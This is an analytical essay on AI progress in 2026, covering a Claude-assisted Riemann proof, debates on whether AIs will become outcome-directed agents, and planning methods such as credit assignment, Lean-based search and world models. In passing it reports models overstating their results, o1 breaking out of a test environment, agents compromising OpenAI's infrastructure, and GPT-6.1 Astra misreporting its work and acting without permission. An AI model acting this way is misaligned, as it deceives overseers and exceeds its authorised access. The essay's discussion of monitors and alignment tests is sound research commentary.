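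Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes who did what. Alpöge chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was already new, and he found the right place to apply them in the full problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says he has little mastery of one subject that the later steps rely on.

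He gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov, who settled a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov used functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced this repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would have 1,000 links. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

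The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result truly amazing but thinks that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Claude's failed attempt in August fits that view, though one failure doesn't show what a model could have done alone by November. OpenAI's October results show that models can solve many lesser problems with no guidance beyond the prompt. Alpöge's timeline begins with one of those results and ends 41 days later, so he also took ideas from one company's model to another's.

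### New results and new concepts

Byrnes allows that models can combine old ideas in new ways. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar distinction in March when he said, as Williams reports, that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. A model that proved it by finding a new connection would fit Byrnes's theory, but one that invented a new type of mathematics would be a serious problem for the theory.

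It is too early to say which of these the proof contains. Williams writes that it is too long and rough to judge whether it will supply ideas for the rest of mathematics. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it still relies on 13 statements that it takes from the Lean version or leaves for later. The situation is improving quickly, and a shortened proof of 76,000 lines appeared within five days of the announcement.

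De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people understanding, and that these AI proofs don't. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but whether a model can invent is a different question, because it can produce a new idea before people understand it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the result to Move 37, a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake. The comparison is relevant here because AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through RL. However, by the end of the game people could see why Move 37 worked, and they can't yet see why most of this proof works.

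The Lean version also bears on the dispute about notes. Once someone has proved a lemma in Lean, any later step can use it without repeating the proof. A model with fixed weights can therefore produce a long series of results that appear nowhere in its training data, each building on earlier ones, without having to understand them all in one pass. This supports the commenter who thought that writing could carry results from late layers back to early ones, although mathematics is the most favourable case, since a program guarantees that each note is true. It doesn't settle the question about concepts, because a new lemma can be made entirely of existing terms.

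Mathematicians could look for new concepts in the proof's definitions. If Claude introduced an object that isn't in the literature, and using it made many separate arguments much shorter, it would be hard to deny that the object was a new concept. Rubinstein has already listed the published results that the proof uses, which should make such objects easier to spot.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* concludes that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but that models can still reach new insights without learning that way. This seems right whatever researchers find.

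### Inventing a training method

The commenter who defended notes also argued that even if models could never invent something like linear algebra, they might not need to in order to automate AI research. The field already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and machine learning, and he thought these could still easily yield many useful improvements.

Epoch AI (October 2026) tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score by 20 points, Sol's would have raised it by 3 points and Fable's by 0.4. Both models overstated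 their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models already knew about the human method and did better, but still didn't fully solve the task, so a missing idea can't fully explain why models fell short. These two may have been worse at choosing experiments or getting the details right. The test involved only one method and four models, so it provides little evidence about how often models would succeed at AI research in general.

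In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

These failures count against the idea that AI research will be easy to automate because it needs few new concepts. They give little support to Byrnes's account of what models lack, since nothing in them points to concepts that a model couldn't hold in its prompt. They fit his argument about selection better, because models that overstate their own results would be bad at choosing which of their ideas to train on, and a sealed box of them would soon accumulate mistakes. Lean catches such mistakes in mathematics, but a training method is harder to check because a small gain may be due to chance or disappear in a larger model.

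### Which predictions have held up?

Forecasts that AI would not soon solve the hardest problems in mathematics have been the least accurate. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement.

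Byrnes's own prediction is harder to judge. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that language models will never get far beyond what people have written if they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, but that someone may find a way to push them further by making them choose actions for their consequences. He expected the first outcome, followed by a new kind of AI. The Riemann proof counts against that expectation because it goes well beyond what people had worked out. But it doesn't refute his broader claim that one of the two would happen, because Claude has had a great deal of reinforcement learning and might be an early case of the second.

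One commenter described a similar experience. He had long argued that learning from the prompt alone would not be enough, and he still thought so, but he found that relying on this view had made his predictions worse overall. He now leaned towards betting that small changes would be enough, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning. Such a system could succeed without contradicting what Byrnes says about frozen models, because its weights would change.

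Byrnes's central claims about frozen models remain untested. The linear-algebra experiment would be expensive, but other writers have suggested a cheaper, related one using Talkie, a model trained without modern data. Researchers could put recent scientific discoveries in one copy's prompt, train a second copy on the same material, and compare how well the two build on it. Byrnes would expect the second copy to do far better. If the first did nearly as well, especially after RL had taught it to take good notes, that would seriously weaken his argument.

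Researchers could also run a small sealed-box experiment in mathematics. They could give models Lean and a library of known results, keep out all new human work for several months, and see whether later proofs depend on concepts the models had invented earlier. If the models produced thousands of theorems but no definitions worth reusing, that would match what Byrnes's theory predicts.

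## Will developers keep building outcome-directed agents?

Byrnes's forecast depends on both the limits of language models and what developers want. If companies could earn just as much from systems that only answer questions, they would have little reason to build agents that plan for outcomes. Several writers think companies can't, because agents are more useful and may also learn better.

### Advice or action

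In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. An agent calculates which action scores highest and carries it out. A tool can do the same planning and search, but it shows the result to a person, who decides whether to act on it.

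The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will usually prefer agents. Someone who opens Google Maps wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Human approval also takes time, which matters more as the AI gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the original working time, and an AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

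$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which a person spends approving decisions. If an AI does the other nine hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours. If it works a hundred times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, and approvals take up 92% of that time. However fast the AI becomes, the job can't be done more than ten times faster unless someone cuts back the approvals.

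Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI used as a tool might recommend becoming an agent. Its owner might ask for the best plan that uses the available resources. The AI may be the most effective of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner could still say no, and the post calls this argument somewhat weaker.

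This is a good argument against having a person approve every step, but a weaker one for giving an AI broad goals. A high-frequency trading program places orders too quickly for anyone to approve them, yet the firm can tightly limit what it buys and how much it spends. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

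### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because a system that can act can choose its own data. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample melted at one temperature. A learner that receives tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand to find the melting point to within a degree. A learner that picks each temperature needs about ten, because it can always test the middle of the remaining range, and ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, choosing examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error of ε on such a problem from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

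AlphaGo is a larger example. It became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just give advice. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act, and operates long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. Real agents don't always have enough data, and an agent that acts when it should have asked can do worse than a tool.

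Much of the learning argument also concerns modest kinds of action. Gwern counts a network as acting when it selects which part of its input to attend to, how long to compute, or which examples to train on. A program can do all of these without any preference about the state of the world. The success of language models is further evidence that a great deal of intelligence can come from predicting fixed data, and Gwern concedes that RL "is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Developers can build an agent that gets most of its intelligence from a predictor. So the learning argument explains why RL techniques have spread better than it explains why anyone would want an AI with far-reaching goals.

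### Byrnes's either-or

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines an AI doing what people would most like it to do, such as founding a company and running it for years, or inventing a new branch of science. Random actions would practically never achieve either, and Byrnes thinks that in practice only outcome-directed search or imitation can explain how the AI finds the right ones.

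His forecasts therefore assume that either language models will keep relying mainly on imitation and developers will eventually replace them with another kind of AI, or someone will take language models far beyond human-written data by making them choose actions for their consequences.

In both cases, the most capable systems end up outcome-directed. Byrnes expects the first case but thinks it hardly matters for his conclusion. He points to the $100 trillion economy that people invented for themselves, and sees a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AIs that could do the same kind of thing.

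He also expects this market to overcome technical disappointments. If a system trained with RL and search turns out to have no long-term goals, he predicts that researchers will treat this as a problem and work until they solve it, because they want AIs that can carry out long and inventive plans. He points out that the moon landing happened only because some people explicitly wanted it to. He also doubts that developers would keep a safety measure that penalises an AI for plans unlike any it has seen before. The penalty would block the new ideas that made the AI worth building, so he thinks developers would eventually be disappointed with the results and lower it.

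### Is there a third option?

Language models will either keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation or they won't. The disagreement is about what Byrnes assumes in each case. In the first, he assumes that imitation can't take a model far beyond its data, which nobody has properly tested. In the second, he assumes that outcome-directed choice is the only thing that can take a model that far.

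Some commenters on Byrnes's essay suggested that a model might learn from people how to pursue a long project, and so acquire human-like goals along with the skill. If this worked, it would be a third explanation of how an AI achieves impressive things, because the model would be imitating people who plan for outcomes. But the model would still choose actions for their results, so it would be an outcome-directed agent. The suggestion challenges Byrnes's view of what these agents would be like more than his prediction that developers will build them.

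A better candidate for a third option is to select results outside the model, as Lean does in mathematics. Thousands of models could each prove one lemma at a time, while mathematicians choose which results to build on. Consequences would still determine which results are kept, but no model would need a goal that outlasts its lemma. This would work less well for running a company, because nobody can quickly check a ten-year strategy, and someone has to keep adjusting it in the meantime. A person could do this, but then Gwern's point about delay applies.

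People could also decide not to build such systems, or settle for less capable ones. Byrnes predicts that researchers will keep going until they succeed, but that depends on human choices, and a large market doesn't make it certain. Developers' actions in 2026 are better evidence on this point than any argument about algorithms.

### Research interns and researchers

OpenAI has the clearest stated aim, which is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". It uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

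OpenAI's own staff now use agents heavily. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

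OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So the company has a system that finishes assigned tasks, and its researchers use as much of it as they can.

The planned researcher is more ambitious. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says that people would supervise it, and that having reasons to build it doesn't necessarily mean the company should pursue rapid self-improvement by AI. But choosing questions differs from answering them, because choosing well requires some idea of which results would be worth having years from now.

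Other laboratories also want more independent systems. The If Anyone Builds It page *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that laboratories are trying to make their AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their developers intend it. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The site accompanies a book that warns against building superintelligence, so it is arguing a case, but its account of what users want agrees with how OpenAI's own staff behave.

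Companies also buy RL environments, though the estimate of data spending that Byrnes cites doesn't show how much of that spending is on environments. Companies buy them to get models that complete tasks whose results can be checked, which is poor evidence that they want models with aims of their own.

### What happens when a company slows down

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how strong the pressure is to keep building these agents. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with new restrictions. It paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, after setting stricter requirements for the training environment.

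Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a strong reason not to fall behind, and a pause at one company doesn't stop the other.

Restricting one model does not necessarily reduce the total amount of training. In August, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure environments because of early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI says this happened because computing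 power stays valuable and flexible, so researchers find other uses for it.

This only partly supports Byrnes's picture of developers who keep going. OpenAI did stop some of its most important work for weeks because of what its agents had done. In a policy statement, it also backs international standards for when development should slow or stop, even if they slow progress. But a company that sincerely supports such standards may still find it hard to slow or stop alone.

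### Companies built around experience

Other developers think language models are the wrong starting point. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to reach superintelligence through RL. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). This was Europe's largest ever seed round (a new company's first major investment).

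By September, Silver had brought in six more cofounders. Four had been his colleagues at DeepMind, and three of those had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run the company's RL work. The other two cofounders came from the AI company InstaDeep and from Flying Fish, a venture capital firm that was one of Ineffable's first investors.

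Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton describes having a goal as a central part of intelligence and says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The founders aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

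These companies are the best evidence that some developers want outcome-directed agents of the kind Byrnes describes. Sutton thinks a system without a goal would be missing something essential, which is similar to Byrnes's prediction that researchers will treat a lack of goals as a defect. But a large investment shows only that investors consider success possible and very profitable, not that they consider it likely. It is also little evidence of what customers will buy, because a seed investor is paying for research.

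### Bounded services

Nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report that AI can become extremely capable without turning into a single agent with broad goals. He expects a growing collection of services instead, each of which does a defined job with limited time and resources and then delivers a result. Services could also do the work of developing new AI systems, so on his view even rapid self-improvement doesn't require an agent with the goal of improving itself.

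For example, a company that wants a new battery might use one service to propose materials, another to simulate them, and a third to design a factory. Each may search very hard for a good answer, but none is designed to get the company to sell batteries. People combine the results and decide what to do next. According to Gwern's essay, Drexler's report argues that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agents.

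Byrnes's position is closer to Drexler's than it may appear, since he is happy for ruthlessly outcome-directed AIs to play chess or design chips. They differ over whether bounded systems will be enough. The obvious weak point of Drexler's services model is coordination between the services. If a single agent could coordinate them faster than a committee of people, Gwern's argument about delay would apply to the committee. Drexler doesn't claim that nobody will build such agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying of worries about them that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

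Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has proposed an AI system that would have no goals and would not try to change the world. His "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the idea.

A Scientist AI, the best-known alternative to agents, could help people do research, and it could also supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and another program would block the action if that probability was too high. Even if Gwern is right about the market, this gives developers a reason to build a non-agentic system, because companies selling agents could build one into their agents to make them more reliable.

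### A model that didn't ask first

Customers have their own reasons to want limits on how agents pursue outcomes. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it to work for hours without help, but doesn't want it to send the company's code to an outside service just because that's quicker. If an agent does this occasionally, checking its work may cost more than the labour it saves.

OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from beginning to end without human help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to external tools and services even when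 this might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's decision to give up a nearly ready product while a close rival was still releasing models counts against a simple version of the claim that competition always favours the more capable agent. The product was also a real example of an agent that failed the condition in Gwern's proof, because it hadn't learned when to stop acting and ask.

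Zeff reports that OpenAI nevertheless expected its future models to be even more capable, and that it would concentrate on their safety. It had already introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. Such tests give developers a reason to build agents that finish more work while staying within their instructions. How well this works depends on what the tests can detect, and a model that is less honest about its own actions is harder to test.

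### Finishing a task and keeping a goal

A customer can want an agent that finishes tasks without wanting one that has open-ended goals. Most of the evidence from 2026 shows demand for agents that finish tasks. OpenAI's staff give agents defined pieces of work, companies buy environments made of tasks, and a model that went beyond what users had asked for never reached them. Demand for agents with open-ended goals appears mainly in research plans and the funding of new laboratories, with little sign of it among customers.

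This is a problem for the strongest reading of Byrnes's argument, on which there will be market demand for AIs that care about the distant future for its own sake. It is less of a problem for his prediction that developers will build outcome-directed agents. Customers may assign long tasks even if nobody wants an AI with long-term goals of its own, and those tasks can require much of the same machinery. An agent told to fix a bug might finish within the hour, but one told to keep a website running has no natural stopping point, and one told to make a company profitable within five years has to choose today's actions for their effects years later.

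A five-year assignment still differs from a goal of the agent's own. If the owner decides to sell the company in the third year, a good agent drops the plan and helps with the sale. An agent that wanted the profits for their own sake might argue, delay or hide the buyer's letter. Customers will pay for an agent that persists through obstacles, but not one that resists when they change their minds, so developers have a commercial reason to train for one without the other. This may be technically hard, since OpenAI's difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that training a model to persist through obstacles can make it less willing to accept a user's change of mind.

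## How could language models be turned into stronger planners?

Developers can try to make a pretrained language model plan better without replacing it. They can train it on longer tasks, use a checking program to search through its suggestions, have it predict the results of its actions, give it a lasting memory, or divide a task among several copies. Many systems combine these methods.

### Rewards for long tasks

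Telling which actions led to a reward, known as the credit assignment problem, gets harder as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem. An attempt at a maths question usually takes between 500 and 30,000 tokens, while an agent's attempt at a task can take 100 turns and often reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. The training method GRPO spreads credit evenly over an attempt, so if a wrong command at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, training can make dozens of sound later actions less likely too.

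One way to make language models stronger planners is to give them credit for intermediate achievements. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reached two milestones in a household task before it failed. Credit for the milestones preserves the useful steps that led to them, but it requires knowing what the milestones are.

Another remedy is to train a second network to estimate the chance of success, V, in each state s. Each action then gets credit for the change it makes:

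$$\text{credit}_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of fixing a bug. It reads the error log, which raises the chance to 70%, and then edits the wrong file, which lowers it to 20%. The first action gets a credit of +0.3 and the second −0.5, even if the agent later fixes the bug.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses a method of this kind and reports better results on five agent benchmarks with three base models. It also reports that such a network can predict results well overall while becoming less reliable at ranking actions, especially those far from the end of the task. This is a serious weakness for training planners, because the choices that shape a long plan often come early. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the second network. It combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for single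 steps, in proportions that depend on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on two benchmarks, but the models had only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The most direct way to measure an action's effect on the reward is to return to the moment before it and continue the task several times with that action and several times with an alternative. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of that effect if every run starts from exactly the same state and continues under the same conditions. In one software setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Measuring the action at every turn of one attempt, with four continuations for each of two actions, would take about 34 million tokens. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't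 be undone.

Reading the log takes less work, but it may not be enough to show whether an action helps. Suppose an agent restarts a server every time it freezes and at no other time, the log doesn't record the freezes, and the task always succeeds. Restarting may have saved the task. Or the frozen server might have recovered by itself, and restarting a healthy one would have broken it. The log would look the same in both cases, so we can't determine from the log alone whether restarting helps or harms on average.

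Long attempts take a lot of compute, even without careful grading. R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per step. If each attempt were 131,000 tokens long, one step would take 67 million tokens, and the full run of 10,400 steps would take about 700 billion.

Checkable rewards also aren't always available. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined most closely, 32 were partly a response to the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps. For many long tasks, the final result is hard to check too. Automated tests can check a bug fix in minutes, but they can't show whether a five-year research plan was wise. A model trained to judge results can supply a reward in such cases, but long training on its scores risks reward hacking.

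### Search with a checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with search and Lean, a program that checks proofs. The model first learned to imitate human proofs written in Lean and then improved through RL. *NanoProof* (2026) is an open system whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Its network takes the remaining goals as input and suggests tactics, which are single proof steps. Lean applies each tactic and returns either an error or a new list of goals. NanoProof builds a tree of these possibilities and uses results from deeper in the tree to update its estimates for earlier steps.

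A simplified version of the rule that AlphaZero-style programs use to pick the next branch is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average estimated value of what followed tactic a, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that point. Suppose two tactics both have a value of 0.3. The first has a probability of 0.7 and has been tried 14 times, while the second has a probability of 0.3 and has been tried twice. Their scores are 0.49 and 0.70, so the search tries the second tactic next, although the network gave it a lower probability.

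The rule corrects the probabilities that the network assigns but still depends on them. The search would need roughly 90,000 tries before it ranked an untried tactic with a value of zero and a probability of 0.001 above an alternative with a value of 0.3. Search can therefore find good steps when the network gives them too low a probability, but it has trouble finding them when that probability is close to zero.

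DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches through whole programs instead of proof steps. A language model rewrites earlier programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the best ones go into later prompts. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems, and set new records on about 20%. One record was the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve does this without training the language model on the problem.

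*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called AlphaProof Nexus that combines the two approaches. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof sketch with gaps, uses AlphaProof to fill them, and revises the sketch. Ten such agents share a database of earlier sketches. Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so it can't rank unfinished sketches for the evolutionary search. Instead, a cheaper model compares the sketches and gives them ratings like those of chess players.

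One of its problems came from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. In an example run, the model guessed that they don't and split the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model then divided that lemma into smaller ones, starting with the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are close together, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest.

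Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler systems on those nine problems. A basic agent that only alternated between writing proofs and checking them with Lean solved all nine. Nexus was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two of the problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof's tree search solved none of them by itself. The researchers chose these problems because Nexus had solved them, so the test probably favoured Nexus, which makes the basic agent's success more impressive.

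Later results have strengthened the case for simple loops. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave a model efficient access to Lean, let it keep revising a proof, and had it summarise what it had learned whenever Lean rejected a submission. On five open Erdős problems, h1 did better than the full Nexus system at lower cost, with the same language model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it also settled 8 of 236 other problems listed as open. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours, and the proofs were up to 7,124 lines long. In RL with attempts that long, a single reward could take nearly four days to arrive.

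A simple loop can do this well because it can keep the parts of a proof that Lean has verified. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and the model has a 50% chance of proving each one per attempt. If it had to write the whole proof in one go, it would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the model retries only the ones that failed, it needs about 20 lemma attempts. The loop doesn't need a search tree, since the model chooses what to try next in its written reasoning.

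*OEIS Open* (2026) found that general models with simple tools resolved 22% to 30% of the 492 conjectures that Nexus attempted, compared with 9% for Nexus, at a similar cost. The general models were newer than those Nexus used, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. Moalla and colleagues' comparisons with matched models are better evidence that strong models increasingly do their own searching.

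All these systems need a reliable checker, because a search finds whatever the checker accepts. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, it produced a short disproof. The formal statement was missing a hypothesis, so the disproof was valid but didn't apply to the real theorem. Outside mathematics, it is usually harder to notice that a test has left out something people care about.

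When tests are slow or expensive, making better use of each result also helps. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents run their own experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring. On two design tasks, the system needed far fewer evaluations to match the final quality of versions that didn't run experiments, at a comparable cost.

### Predicting results before acting

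Some actions have no checker, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. A language model can act as its own world model by describing the state that would follow each possible action. It can then compare the predicted states and choose an action without trying any first.

Suppose a ferry can carry one car at a time, and two cars are waiting at the west dock. The model predicts that the first car boards but wrongly describes the ferry as still empty, so it predicts that the second car can board too. It then predicts that one crossing takes both cars to the east dock. In reality, the second car can't board and stays at the west dock, so every later step that depends on that car being at the east dock is wrong.

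Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, measured how such errors build up in a ferry puzzle. They used a language model to turn descriptions of states and actions into lists of numbers, and trained a small network to predict the numbers for the next state. The system picked the right next state out of 1,000 candidates 95.3% of the time when each step started from the true state, but 68.3% of the time when each step started from its own last prediction.

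Replacing each prediction with the nearest real state before continuing brought accuracy back to 94.2%. This works because it removes small errors before they can grow, but it requires a list of possible states, which an agent running a company wouldn't have. The network also learned little that carried over to new kinds of puzzle. The right state was among its top five out of 128 candidates 99.7% of the time for puzzles it had trained on, but 6.6% of the time for unfamiliar kinds, where guessing would give 3.9%.

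*Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) notes that when a model keeps its past text predictions in its input, errors from every earlier step can affect later ones. To address this, the paper studies passing only a summary of the current state from one step to the next.

Search can make prediction errors worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may exploit a world model's mistakes and prefer plans that could never succeed. The faulty ferry plan, for example, is attractive because it seems to save a trip. Suppose none of 20 plans would work, and the model wrongly predicts success for 5% of such plans. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan looks successful is 64%, rising to 99% with 100 plans.

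One way to reduce these errors is to compare the language model's predictions with those of a small network trained on real transitions. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) had an agent reconsider whenever the two disagreed strongly. It succeeded on 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for an agent that only replanned. However, they tested this with a program that simulated GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the improvement may not carry over to current models.

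Better predictions help only if the model uses them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try actions in a simulator before taking them. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Most models still did slightly worse on average with access to the simulator, though the GPT-5 family did not. Some used it less than 1% of the time, and models misused about 15% of the predictions. Reinforcement learning might teach models when to simulate, since attempts that used the simulator well would succeed more often.

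### Lasting memory

An agent that works for months also has to keep what it learns. The simplest method is to write notes and put them in later prompts. In h1, each summary lists verified progress, lessons from failed attempts and the names of useful lemmas. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summarizing. People can read and correct the facts and instructions in the notes, but the model loses whatever it didn't write down, and long notes take up space in the prompt.

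Developers could train models to take better notes. A model would do one task, write notes, and then use them on a related task, and the reward would depend on both results. This needs no new kind of network, but as with other long tasks, it is hard to tell which actions led to the reward, because a useful note may not help until much later.

Periodic fine-tuning puts information into the weights instead. AlphaProof, for example, can use RL to adapt its network to a single problem while working on it, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes. Another method, context distillation, has a model answer questions with a document in its prompt, then trains it to give the same answers without the document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective as

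$$\min_{\theta_c}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here c is the document, x a question and y an answer. With the new weights θ_c, the model should give the same answers without c that it gave with c under the original weights θ. An agent could use its record of a week's work as the document. Details that no practice question covers may be lost. The method is also slow. With 100 generated questions per passage, it took more than ten minutes and reached 65% of the score the model got when it could read the passage.

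Doc-to-LoRA trains a separate network once to write such weight updates directly. The updates are in a compact form called LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing large one:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

A matrix of 2,304 by 9,216 has about 21 million entries, but at the size Charakorn and colleagues used, B and A together have only 92,160. The number α sets the strength of the update. The network reads the language model's activations for a document and outputs B and A for each layer. On the same passages, this took about a tenth of a second and reached 87% of the score the language model gets with the passage available.

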